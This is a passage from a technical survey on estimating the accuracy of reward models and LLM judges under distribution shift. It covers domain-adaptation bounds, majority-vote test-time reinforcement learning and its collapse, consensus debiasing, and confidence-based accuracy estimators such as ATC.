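The theorem places no such limit on f. The proof shows that nearby pairs of answers have similar errors because r gives them similar rewards. But one step replaces the error with the average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), which does not contain f. This expression equals the error only when y is the worse answer and y′ the better one. With the answers in random order, it would average 1/2 for every reward model, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

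The bound fails in a small example. The development request asks for code for version 1 of a library, and the deployment request asks for the same code for version 2. The requests differ by one character, so let them be 0.01 apart. Answer A works only in version 1, answer B works only in version 2, and the two answers are 1 apart. The reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of −2 whichever version is requested, so K is 4. Its development error is σ(−4), or 0.018. According to the theorem, its deployment error is at most 0.018 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.038, but the actual error is σ(4), or 0.982.

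Requiring f to be smooth would not repair the theorem, because the error depends on which answer is better, however small the difference. Suppose A is better than B by 0.005 for version 1 and worse by 0.005 for version 2. Then f changes very little between the two requests, but the better answer still flips and the errors are the same as before.

A similar bound does hold if the better answer in every pair leads by at least some margin γ, and f changes by at most M per unit of distance. Reversing a preference then requires moving the pair of answers by a total of at least 2γ/M. If V is the Wasserstein distance between the domains' pairs, counting the movement of both answers, at most a share MV/(2γ) of the pairs can flip. The bound becomes

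deployment error ≤ development error + (K/4 + M/(2γ)) × V.

A team cannot learn M or γ from unlabelled data, because both describe the true preferences.

The theorem also uses W, the distance between the texts, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. The theorem would apply to embeddings only if the same embedding deserved the same score in both domains. This condition fails when the better Korean answers move to 0 and the worse ones to 1, even though the embeddings then match perfectly.

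### The term that unlabelled data cannot measure

An older bound for classifiers includes a term for this kind of failure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any classifier h in a given class,

deployment error of h ≤ development error of h + D/2 + λ,

plus a term for sampling error. The divergence D measures how differently the classifiers in the class can behave in the two domains. To calculate it, take two classifiers from the class, compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain, and find the two classifiers for which this rate changes most. D is twice that change. Estimating it requires only unlabelled data.

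The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total of development error and deployment error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If h* is the classifier that achieves it, h's deployment error is at most h*'s deployment error plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in deployment. That rate can exceed the rate in development by at most D/2. In development, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their development errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

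In the example with the swapped Korean answers, D is 0 because the embeddings match exactly. But any classifier that is right about English is wrong about Korean, and one that gives every answer the same label is wrong half the time in each language. So λ is 1, and the bound correctly allows a deployment error of 100%. Calculating λ requires deployment labels, so a team without them has to assume it is small.

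Alignment can also make λ larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives an example with one-dimensional inputs in which one classifier makes no mistakes in either domain. After a transformation that aligns the domains perfectly, every classifier has a large joint error, and the better it does in development, the worse it does in deployment. So even if a team has good reason to think one classifier could handle both domains, this may no longer be true after training.

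A difference in the share of harmful texts between domains is enough to make a safety classifier err when their embeddings are matched. Suppose 50% of development texts are harmful but only 10% of deployment texts are. If the two sets of embeddings match perfectly, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of texts in both domains. A classifier that makes no errors in development therefore flags 50% of deployment texts, at least 40% of which it should not have flagged as a share of all deployment texts. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound of this type and calls the approach fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ.

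DIAL's preference pairs largely avoid this problem, because every pair in both domains contains one better and one worse answer. A harm classifier trained the same way would not have that protection.

Some theorems omit λ by making a different assumption. *Towards Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Domain-Transformer* (2022) omits it by assuming that the true labelling functions of both domains belong to the class of functions the model can learn.

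### Unlabelled answers first, labels later

A few deployment labels reduce the dependence on λ. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted average of the errors in both domains, with weight α on the deployment error. This average differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(D/2 + λ), so the unmeasurable λ contributes less to the bound as α grows.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to read a prompt with two answers and output "A" or "B" for the better one. The model first learns to write two answers to each prompt, using answers without preference labels. It then learns to predict human preferences from labelled pairs. Label smoothing treats each label as only 90% certain, so training does not reward the model for confidence above 90%.

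On RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs unlike the training data, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 85.1% accuracy. The same kind of model without the first stage reached 80.7% with label smoothing and 80.0% without it. The unlabelled answers did not come from RewardBench, so this gain reflects better general training, not adaptation to deployment data.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test of adaptation on summaries. They first trained three of four models on 100,000 pairs of unlabelled answers, then trained all four on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries.

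| Unlabelled answers in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General answers, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General answers, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Unlabelled summaries helped the most, with a gain of 18.2 points, but answers to other kinds of prompts already gave a gain of 10.9. All four models also had the 5,000 labels from the deployment domain, so the test does not show how much unlabelled summaries would help without those labels.

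Wu and Choudhury's baseline that predicts the next word in deployment text is closer to that case, and it did no better than training on development preferences alone, except on the essays. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in model size and training task. Still, the result fits the idea that unlabelled text helps a model represent answers but doesn't show which answers people prefer.

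*GRAM-R2* (2025), the successor to GRAM, uses self-training on unlabelled data to teach a reward model to write out reasons for its preferences.

### Evidence from 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DIAL. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies strong reward models trained under the supervision of weaker ones, proposes measures that would suit a replication. It reports the gain in development and the gain on an unseen domain separately, then penalises the unseen-domain gain if performance in development has fallen. Wu and Choudhury's tables give only deployment results, so they don't show whether alignment made DIAL worse on the original domain.

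Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested pseudo-labelling, a different remedy for missing preferences. A larger "teacher" model answers prompts from the deployment domain, and the researchers label its answer as better than the dataset's original one. They then train language models on these pairs, either directly or through a reward model.

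In the paper's safety test, the labelled preferences were about cybercrime and the deployment prompts were about violence. Llama-3.1-8B's deployment responses passed an automated moderation check 39.5% of the time with a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences, and 95.6% of the time with pseudo-labels.

This improvement may have little to do with a better reward model, because the language model also learned directly from the teacher's answers. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, reached 95.6% after learning from those answers, without any preference training. The check also measures only whether responses are safe, so a model that refused every request would score very well.

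With DPO, pseudo-labels for news articles, the deployment domain, raised the share of Llama's news summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to human ones from 58% to 79%. Pseudo-labels for Reddit posts, the development domain, raised it only to 63%, so most of the gain came from using deployment prompts rather than from a stronger teacher.

But the summaries also became much more alike. About 10% of them followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses". This was close to the teacher's rate and far above the 0.2% in human summaries. The judge's win rates didn't reflect this similarity because each summary was fluent when read alone.

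## Using agreement among models as a substitute for labels

Karouzos and colleagues used a single teacher model to supply the missing preferences. A team can instead ask several models, or ask one model several times, and treat the most common answer as the label.

Voting improves accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the right yes/no verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of answers and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If the judges always err on the same answers, the majority is right on only 80%. If the mistakes always come in pairs, with two judges wrong and one right, the majority is right on only 70%, which is worse than each judge alone.

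The judges that err together also agree more. They are unanimous on every answer, while the independent judges are unanimous on only 52%. A team that took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore choose the less accurate panel. (Disagreement is more informative, since it can prove that some judge is wrong, as a later section explains.)

Real panels are closer to the bad case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven developers on questions about how two sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the trusted label. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, so these nine are equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could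 not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Voting helped a little, since the average judge was right on 67.5%. Kohli stresses that the best single judge did about as well as the panel (71.8%), but a team without labels would not know which judge that was. People also disagree about many of these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be on questions with no clear answer.

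*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The researchers compared preferred and rejected answers in samples of 100 pairs. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

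### Pulling each judge towards the panel

*UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel's consensus to correct judges that favour or mark down their own answers. On one set of prompts, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges.

Each judge compares answers in pairs, and its verdicts give every answering model an Elo rating, as in chess. After a comparison, a model's rating changes by K × (result − p), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings. K is normally a constant, here 32. A model with a 75% chance of winning gains 8 points if it wins and loses 24 if it doesn't.

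UDA adds a small neural network, the adapter, which sets a separate K for each comparison and replaces the result with a number between 0 and 1. With a K of 10 and a result of 0.6, the winner of the comparison above would lose 1.5 points. The adapter takes as input numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount the judge's preference for answers that resemble its own.

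The training target is the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings. The adapter learns to adjust each judge's ratings so that they are close to this average and correlate with it. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a public benchmark. Ten models both answered the prompts and judged the answers, which produced 450,000 comparisons without human labels.

The researchers then applied the adapter, without retraining it, to 100 new open-ended prompts for which they had human preferences. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of a model's ratings across the ten judges, averaged over the models.

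| Ratings on the 100 new prompts | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's ordinary ratings | 194.0 | 0.651 |
| Each judge's ratings after UDA | 71.0 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer as an input | 65.6 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings | – | 0.89 |

UDA reduced the spread by 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human ratings by 0.16. The first result doesn't imply the second, because the spread measures only how closely the judges agree with one another. In the third row, which leaves out the judge's own answer as an input, the judges agreed even more, but their ratings matched human ratings less well than before any adjustment. A team without human ratings could compare the versions only by their spread, so it would pick this one, the worst in the table.

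The plain average of the ten judges did better than UDA, so averaging is the better choice for a team that already runs all ten. UDA makes more sense for a team that wants to train an adapter once and then run a single judge. The correlations are imprecise because each one compares ratings of only ten models. The paper claims transfer to unseen judges, but its results cover the same ten judges on both sets of prompts.

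It is also unclear how the adapter uses a judge's verdict. In the published formula, the adapter takes only the three answers as input, and its output replaces the verdict. Taken literally, the method predicts the panel's opinion from the text and ignores the judge's decision. The code may differ from the formula. If all ten judges processed the comparisons in the same order, the formula would give them identical ratings in the version without the judge's own answer, yet a spread of 65.6 remained.

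Zhang and colleagues justify the target with a simplified model in which each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias. The total size of the biases then cannot increase, but it may not decrease either. If three judges overrate a model by 80, 100 and 120 points, moving them all to the average removes the spread, but each judge still overrates the model by 100. The researchers acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

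According to the appendix of an earlier version, *UDA* (2025), the method treats all judges as equally informative and may over-correct the good ones. In the appendix's per-judge results, the average correlation with the consensus rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Two of the ten judges account for 78% of that rise, while GPT-4o's correlation fell slightly. UDA may therefore mostly move outlying judges toward the consensus, which helps if those judges are the ones that are wrong.

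### Majority votes as rewards

Consensus has a stronger effect when a model trains on it. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each unlabelled question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. This majority vote acts as the evaluator, so the evaluator changes as the model trains.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on two sets of mathematics problems, AMC23 (40 competition problems) and DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems). They used the correct answers only for measurement, to track the true reward (the share of answers that were correct) alongside the voting reward (the share that matched the majority).

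On the 40 problems, both rewards rose and then levelled off, and the model also improved on AIME24, a separate competition. On the 17,000 problems, the model at first improved about as much as one trained on correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

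The number of problems seems to matter more than the length of training. Every run lasted 600 training steps. Runs on 32 or 128 problems from DAPO-17k stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions. These thresholds come from one small model and one kind of task, so they are a poor guide for other settings.

### Why the voting reward can rise as accuracy falls

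*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question 32 times. Eighteen answers give the same wrong result, ten are correct, and four are wrong in other ways. Under a majority vote, the 18 wrong answers are rewarded and the correct ones get no reward.

Training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the previous model. He and colleagues calculate that if the model fully optimised this objective, the odds of the majority answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β), and all other answers would become less likely in the same proportion. The table applies this to the example with β = 1, with the reward recomputed after each round.

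| Completed rounds | Voting reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% |
| 1 | 78% | 16% |
| 2 | 90% | 7% |
| 3 | 96% | 3% |

Each round of real training moves the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the probability of an answer approaches 1 if it remains the majority answer and each update makes it more common. When the first majority answer is correct, this process makes the model more reliable, which explains the early gains.

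The theorem explains only part of the collapse. If each question's winning answer stayed the same throughout training, the model's final accuracy on those questions would equal the accuracy of its first vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained seven models on DAPO-17k with aggressive settings, and within 14 to 195 steps fewer than 1% of each model's rewards were correct. Unless nearly all the first votes were wrong, training must have changed some majority answers from correct to wrong.

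The researchers suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, while training on many changes its general behaviour. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. After 600 training steps, the model's output distribution had moved about twice as far from the original with 512 problems as with 32.

Training can also be stable when every label is wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always incorrect. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them, and the voting reward was converging as it would in a successful run. The model still improved on two other sets of problems, perhaps because training made it more consistent on questions where its usual answer was correct. Someone using the votes as labels for the 32 problems would have seen high agreement even though every label was wrong.

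The paper proposes using the number of steps before collapse to predict, without labels, how well a model will respond to training on correct answers. But it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones, and detecting that point requires labels. For training at scale, He and colleagues favour rewards from outside the model, such as those from running code or checking a proof, but few safety questions allow such checks.

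### Giving minority answers some reward

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, try to improve on majority voting without adding labels. Their method, DARE, gives an answer a higher basic reward the more often it occurs and the less uncertain the model was when generating it. This reward is n/u divided by the sum of n/u over all the different answers, where n is the number of times the answer occurs and u is its uncertainty (the average entropy of the model's word choices). DARE also adds a bonus for rare but confident answers and discards answers whose basic reward is below a threshold.

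| Accuracy | Untrained model | Majority vote | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 28.6% | 47.3% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 11.4% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 32.6% | 52.9% | 55.7% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest gain, 4 points, amounts to little more than one question. Du and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the new basic reward, but they measure that improvement against the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the basic reward alone beat majority voting by only 0.8 points on AIME and 0.7 on AMC, and the rest of the gain came from the bonus and the threshold.

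DARE still assumes that more probable answers are more likely to be correct. In the 32-answer example, if the model's uncertainty is the same for every answer, the wrong majority gets a basic reward of 0.56 and the correct answer gets 0.31. Both studies train with GRPO, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its question and less likely if below. The average here is about 0.42, so the correct answer would still become rarer. The bonus narrows the gap between the two rewards but cannot reverse it when uncertainty is equal. The correct answer gets the higher basic reward only if its uncertainty is less than 56% (10/18) of the wrong answer's.

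DARE can therefore select a correct minority answer when the model is much more confident in it, but it still favours a wrong answer that is both common and given with high confidence. Du and colleagues also varied how much text the sampled answers had in common. As the overlap grew, accuracy fell sharply with majority voting and more gradually with DARE.

### Training a corrector on labelled questions

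For TRUER, Shen and colleagues train a second language model, the corrector, on sampled answers to other questions that have labels. They give extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, then freeze the corrector so that errors in later votes can't affect it.

On the unlabelled target questions, the corrector reads a solution with the most common answer and gives it a score from 0 to 9. If the score is at least 5, that answer earns the reward. Otherwise, the corrector checks the second most common answer. If it rejects both, no answer to that question earns a reward. In the 32-answer example, a good corrector would reject the 18 wrong answers and reward the 10 correct ones.

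The table shows accuracy for five of the nine configurations, all with a Qwen3-4B corrector. In the third column, majority voting uses about as much computing time as TRUER, excluding the time to train the corrector. The method in the last column uses the correct answers to the target questions as rewards.

| Model and target questions | Majority vote | Majority vote, equal computing time | TRUER | Correct answers |
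|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 69.6% | – | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 56.1% | 59.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME24 | 20.2% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 60.2% | 88.2% |

TRUER beat majority voting in all nine configurations, but extra computing time removed much of its lead in three of the four cases tested. The exception was Llama, whose majority votes were often wrong. TRUER raised its share of correct rewards from 61% to 89%.

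In an audit of 92,160 answers to MATH500 questions, the corrector rewarded 1,081 wrong answers, compared with 4,012 under majority voting on the same answers. But it also raised the number of correct answers that earned no reward from 1,088 to 2,284. Its second check was less reliable. Of the 73 times it accepted the second most common answer, 25 were wrong. On one problem, it rejected an answer of 2 and accepted an answer of 1 with the top score, although the correct answer, 501, was not among the samples.

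Some of TRUER's gain comes from adding a second model rather than from the source labels. On AMC23, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.2% with an untrained Qwen3-4B as the corrector and 59.4% with a trained one. The labels mattered more on AIME24, where accuracy with a smaller corrector, Qwen3-1.7B, was 19.0% when the corrector was untrained, which is below majority voting, and 21.5% when it was trained. The researchers ran some of these comparisons on different hardware, so small differences may have other causes.

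TRUER drops the assumption that the majority is right and assumes instead that the corrector recognises correct solutions to the target questions as well as it does to the source questions. This assumption is fairly easy to meet in the tests because the source and target questions are similar. The source questions for AMC23 came from the 2024 edition of the same competition, and those for AIME24 from the 2025 edition. For Llama on AMC23, the corrector had trained only on MATH problems, a larger change but still within competition mathematics. All the targets have short final answers that a program can group and count. Applying the method to open-ended replies, including most of those a safety judge reads, would first require another way to decide which replies count as the same answer.

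## Estimating a judge's accuracy from its confidence

A team can also leave the judge unchanged and estimate how often its verdicts are wrong. The usual starting point is the judge's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict. If confidence falls in deployment, accuracy has probably fallen too, and the methods below estimate by how much.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

The best-known method is Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two steps:

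1. On the development data, choose a threshold such that the share of verdicts with confidence below it equals the judge's error rate.
2. On the deployment data, find the share of verdicts below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a judge is right on 850 of 1,000 labelled development cases. Its error rate is 15%, so the threshold is the 15th percentile of its confidence on those cases, say 0.72. If 30% of its deployment verdicts have confidence below 0.72, its estimated accuracy in deployment is 70%.

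Some of the 150 development verdicts below the threshold may be right. For example, 90 could be wrong and 60 right, with the other 60 wrong verdicts above the threshold. The estimate is correct as long as these two groups are the same size. In deployment, the estimated error minus the true error equals the share of verdicts that are right but below the threshold, minus the share that are wrong but above it.

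ATC overestimates accuracy when wrong verdicts above the threshold outnumber right verdicts below it. Suppose that, of 1,000 deployment verdicts, 300 are below the threshold, of which 120 are right, and 700 are above it, of which 120 are wrong. The two groups of 120 cancel out, so the estimate of 70% is correct. Now suppose the judge keeps confidently accepting code that relies on a removed library function, and this makes another 200 of the verdicts above the threshold wrong. True accuracy is then 50%, but the estimate is still 70%. If every verdict on some new kind of input were above the threshold, ATC would estimate 100% accuracy on those inputs, however many of the verdicts were wrong.

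### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A simpler estimate is the judge's average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the judge is calibrated. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, note that neural networks are often overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. Their alternative, difference of confidences, takes the development accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If accuracy is 85% in development and average confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.84, average confidence gives an estimate of 84% and difference of confidences gives 76%. The second estimate is right if the judge is equally overconfident in both data sets. (Garg and colleagues print this formula with the development error in place of the accuracy, so the estimated error would fall as confidence falls. This is presumably a slip.)

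The chat-and-code judge from the first section shows how much the accuracy estimate depends on these assumptions. The judge passes chat replies, with a 90% chance of being right, and fails code answers, with a 40% chance. The share of code answers then rises from 20% to 30%.

| | Accuracy of verdicts in deployment |
|---|---|
| Estimate from average confidence | 75% |
| Estimate from difference of confidences | 75% |
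| Estimate from ATC | 70% |
| Truth under covariate shift | 75% |
| Truth under label shift | 70% |

The judge is calibrated in development, so the first two methods agree, and both are right under covariate shift. ATC places its threshold between code and chat, because the judge's error rate in development is 20% and code makes up the least confident 20% of verdicts. The correct verdicts below the threshold are all on incorrect code, and the incorrect verdicts above it are all on incorrect chat replies. Label shift changes the sizes of both groups by the same factor, so they still cancel out and ATC's estimate stays right. With other judges, ATC may not be more accurate under label shift than under covariate shift, but in this case the team would have to know the type of shift to choose the right estimate.

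### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model where a classifier uses two cues, one always reliable and the other sometimes misleading. For a judge, the reliable cue might be the quality of the reasoning, and the misleading cue might be the answer's length.

Suppose length is misleading on 30% of development answers. On the rest, the two cues agree and the judge is right with high confidence. On the misleading answers, the cues conflict, and their combined strength is spread evenly from −1 to 1. A negative strength produces a wrong verdict, and confidence depends only on the absolute value. Half of the verdicts on misleading answers are then wrong, so the overall error rate is 15%. ATC sets its threshold so that the share of verdicts below it matches this error rate. The threshold is therefore at an absolute strength of 0.5, because half of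 the misleading answers have a strength between −0.5 and 0.5. If misleading answers rise to 60% in deployment, the error rate and the share below the threshold both double to 30%, and the estimate is exact.

The estimate can fail if the reliable cue also gets weaker. Suppose the questions are harder, so that the combined strength on misleading answers now runs only from −1 to 0.25. The judge gets 80% of these answers wrong, but its confidence is below the threshold on only 60% of them. Its true error rate is 48% (0.6 × 0.8), while the estimate is 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Garg and colleagues note that this kind of change makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

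### Early results on images and text

Guillory and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On natural shifts, such as drawings of the same objects or frames from videos, accuracy was on average 23 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet images. They used artificially corrupted images to fit a linear relation between the fall in confidence and the fall in accuracy, then applied it to the natural shifts. This cut the error in predicted accuracy by 46%. Standard measures of distance between data sets predicted accuracy on natural shifts less well than average confidence alone. A team therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy falls in proportion to how different the new data look.

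Garg and colleagues compared the methods on a wider range of data. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on development data. The "Agreement" method uses a second model, as explained below.

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
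| CIFAR-10 images, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its advantage was smaller on text. The paper describes ATC as two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but on the reviews and comments its error was only about a third lower than the next best method's. ATC's error was 7.1 points on the toxicity classifier, which is the closest of these models to a safety evaluator. That is above the range of 0.4 to 5.8 that the paper's text gives for this group of data sets.

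Temperature scaling can't improve ATC for this classifier, or for any judge with two possible verdicts, because the same verdicts fall below the threshold with or without scaling.

The last two rows are the most worrying for a judge that meets new kinds of answers. The classes were the same as in development, but the images showed subtypes absent from training, as when a model trained to recognise dogs meets new breeds. ATC's error was 11 to 18 points. In one experiment, fitting a linear relation on familiar subtypes reduced the error of the difference-of-confidences method on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but this was still worse than ATC's 10.2 without such fitting.

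### Agreement between independently trained models

Another method trains two models on the same data with different random choices, then uses their rate of disagreement in deployment as the estimated error rate. For yes/no verdicts, if each model is wrong on a share e of cases and both are wrong on a share b, they disagree on 2(e − b) of cases. This equals e only if b = e/2, so the estimate is correct only when the models share exactly half of their errors.

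Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would disagree on 32% of cases if their errors were independent. If they shared 18 of every 20 errors, they would disagree on only 4% of cases, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 96% instead of the true 80%.

In Garg and colleagues' tests, agreement was often the best of the older methods on images but by far the worst on reviews and comments. The text models all started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have made similar mistakes. Judges fine-tuned from one base model could have the same problem. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under shift even when predictions are consistently wrong. Its method combines the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model.

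### Gradient norms

*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat et al., 2024) measures how strongly one training step on the deployment data would change a classifier's final layer. A large change suggests low accuracy. Since the true labels are missing, the method uses the classifier's own prediction as the label when its confidence exceeds 0.5 and a random label otherwise.

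This score also misses confident mistakes. An input contributes at most (1 − p) times the size of its internal representation, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the input's label. If the label is the classifier's own prediction and its confidence is 0.99, then 1 − p is 0.01 whether the prediction is right or wrong. With only two possible verdicts, confidence is never below 0.5, so the random labels would have almost no effect for most judges.

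Xie and colleagues report R², which is 1 when plotting a score against true accuracy gives a straight line. The table shows averages over three image networks for four of their eleven benchmarks.

| Image data | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.99 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
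| Office-31 (office objects) | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

ATC beat average confidence on Office-31 but did much worse on Office-Home, so its lead in the earlier experiments doesn't hold on every data set. A method that always overestimates accuracy by 20 points would have an R² of 1, so a high R² doesn't show that a method's estimates are accurate. A gradient norm isn't on the same scale as accuracy, and a team needs labelled data sets on which the judge's accuracy varies to convert it into an accuracy estimate.

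### Estimating more than accuracy

Overall accuracy says little about rare harms. If 1.2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that marks everything safe is 98.8% accurate.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating a classifier's accuracy from its confidence. The paper treats temperature scaling, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence (ATC) as versions of one procedure: adjusting confidence until the estimated accuracy matches the true accuracy on development data. MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each class, because classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It can also combine several confidence measures.

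Calibrated probabilities can replace missing labels when estimating a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge flags 100 outputs with an average harm probability of 0.8 and passes 900 with an average of 0.02. This implies about 80 harmful outputs among those flagged and 18 among the rest, for an estimated sensitivity of 80/98, or 82%. If the true average among the passed outputs were 0.04, sensitivity would be only 69%, so small errors in low probabilities can change the estimate substantially.

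Li and colleagues report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They tested 6,572 settings, but all used natural or medical images, and the shifts came mainly from how the images were acquired. The comparison is recent, but the tool's own developers ran it, and it provides no direct evidence about judges.

### Confidence from a language-model judge

The classifiers in these studies output a probability for every label. Most judges write text, so a team has to choose how to obtain a judge's confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways: asking the judge to state its confidence, running it ten times and counting how often it gives the most common verdict, and reading the probabilities of the verdict tokens.

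Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly on 49.7% of pairs. Its calibration error was 39 points with stated confidence, 47 with repeated runs and 45 with token probabilities. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 89%. Using that average to estimate accuracy would make a judge at chance level look excellent. The newer Qwen3-235B chose correctly on 77.4% of pairs, with a calibration error of 12 points. The study did not test what happens when the data shift.

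*Calibrating LLM Judges* comes closer to a test under shift, because it measures the same judges' calibration on several data sets. The table gives calibration errors, in percentage points, for two of its eight judges, both fine-tuned Llama models. The researchers trained their probes (the linear classifiers on internal activations described earlier) on data from the same collection as the first column, but not on data from the other two benchmarks.

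| Judge and source of confidence | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B, stated | 21.3 | 26.3 | 0.7 |
| J1-Llama-8B, probe | 6.9 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B, stated | 7.4 | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| J1-Llama-70B, probe | 1.8 | 7.4 | 14.0 |

Each figure is also an upper limit on the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For the larger judge, the probe's limit rises from 1.8 to 14.0 points on RewardBench, where the probes tend to be underconfident.

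The table also casts doubt on difference of confidences, which assumes that overconfidence is the same on development and deployment data. If the smaller judge's 21.3-point error on PPE Correctness is all overconfidence, a team that used PPE Correctness for development would underestimate the judge's accuracy on RewardBench by about 21 points.

### Coarse or missing confidence

Stated confidence is often too coarse for ATC. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model, Gemma-2-2b, answer 10,705 questions. The model used only 8 different confidence values when it stated its confidence along with the answer, and 13 when it judged the answers in a separate call.

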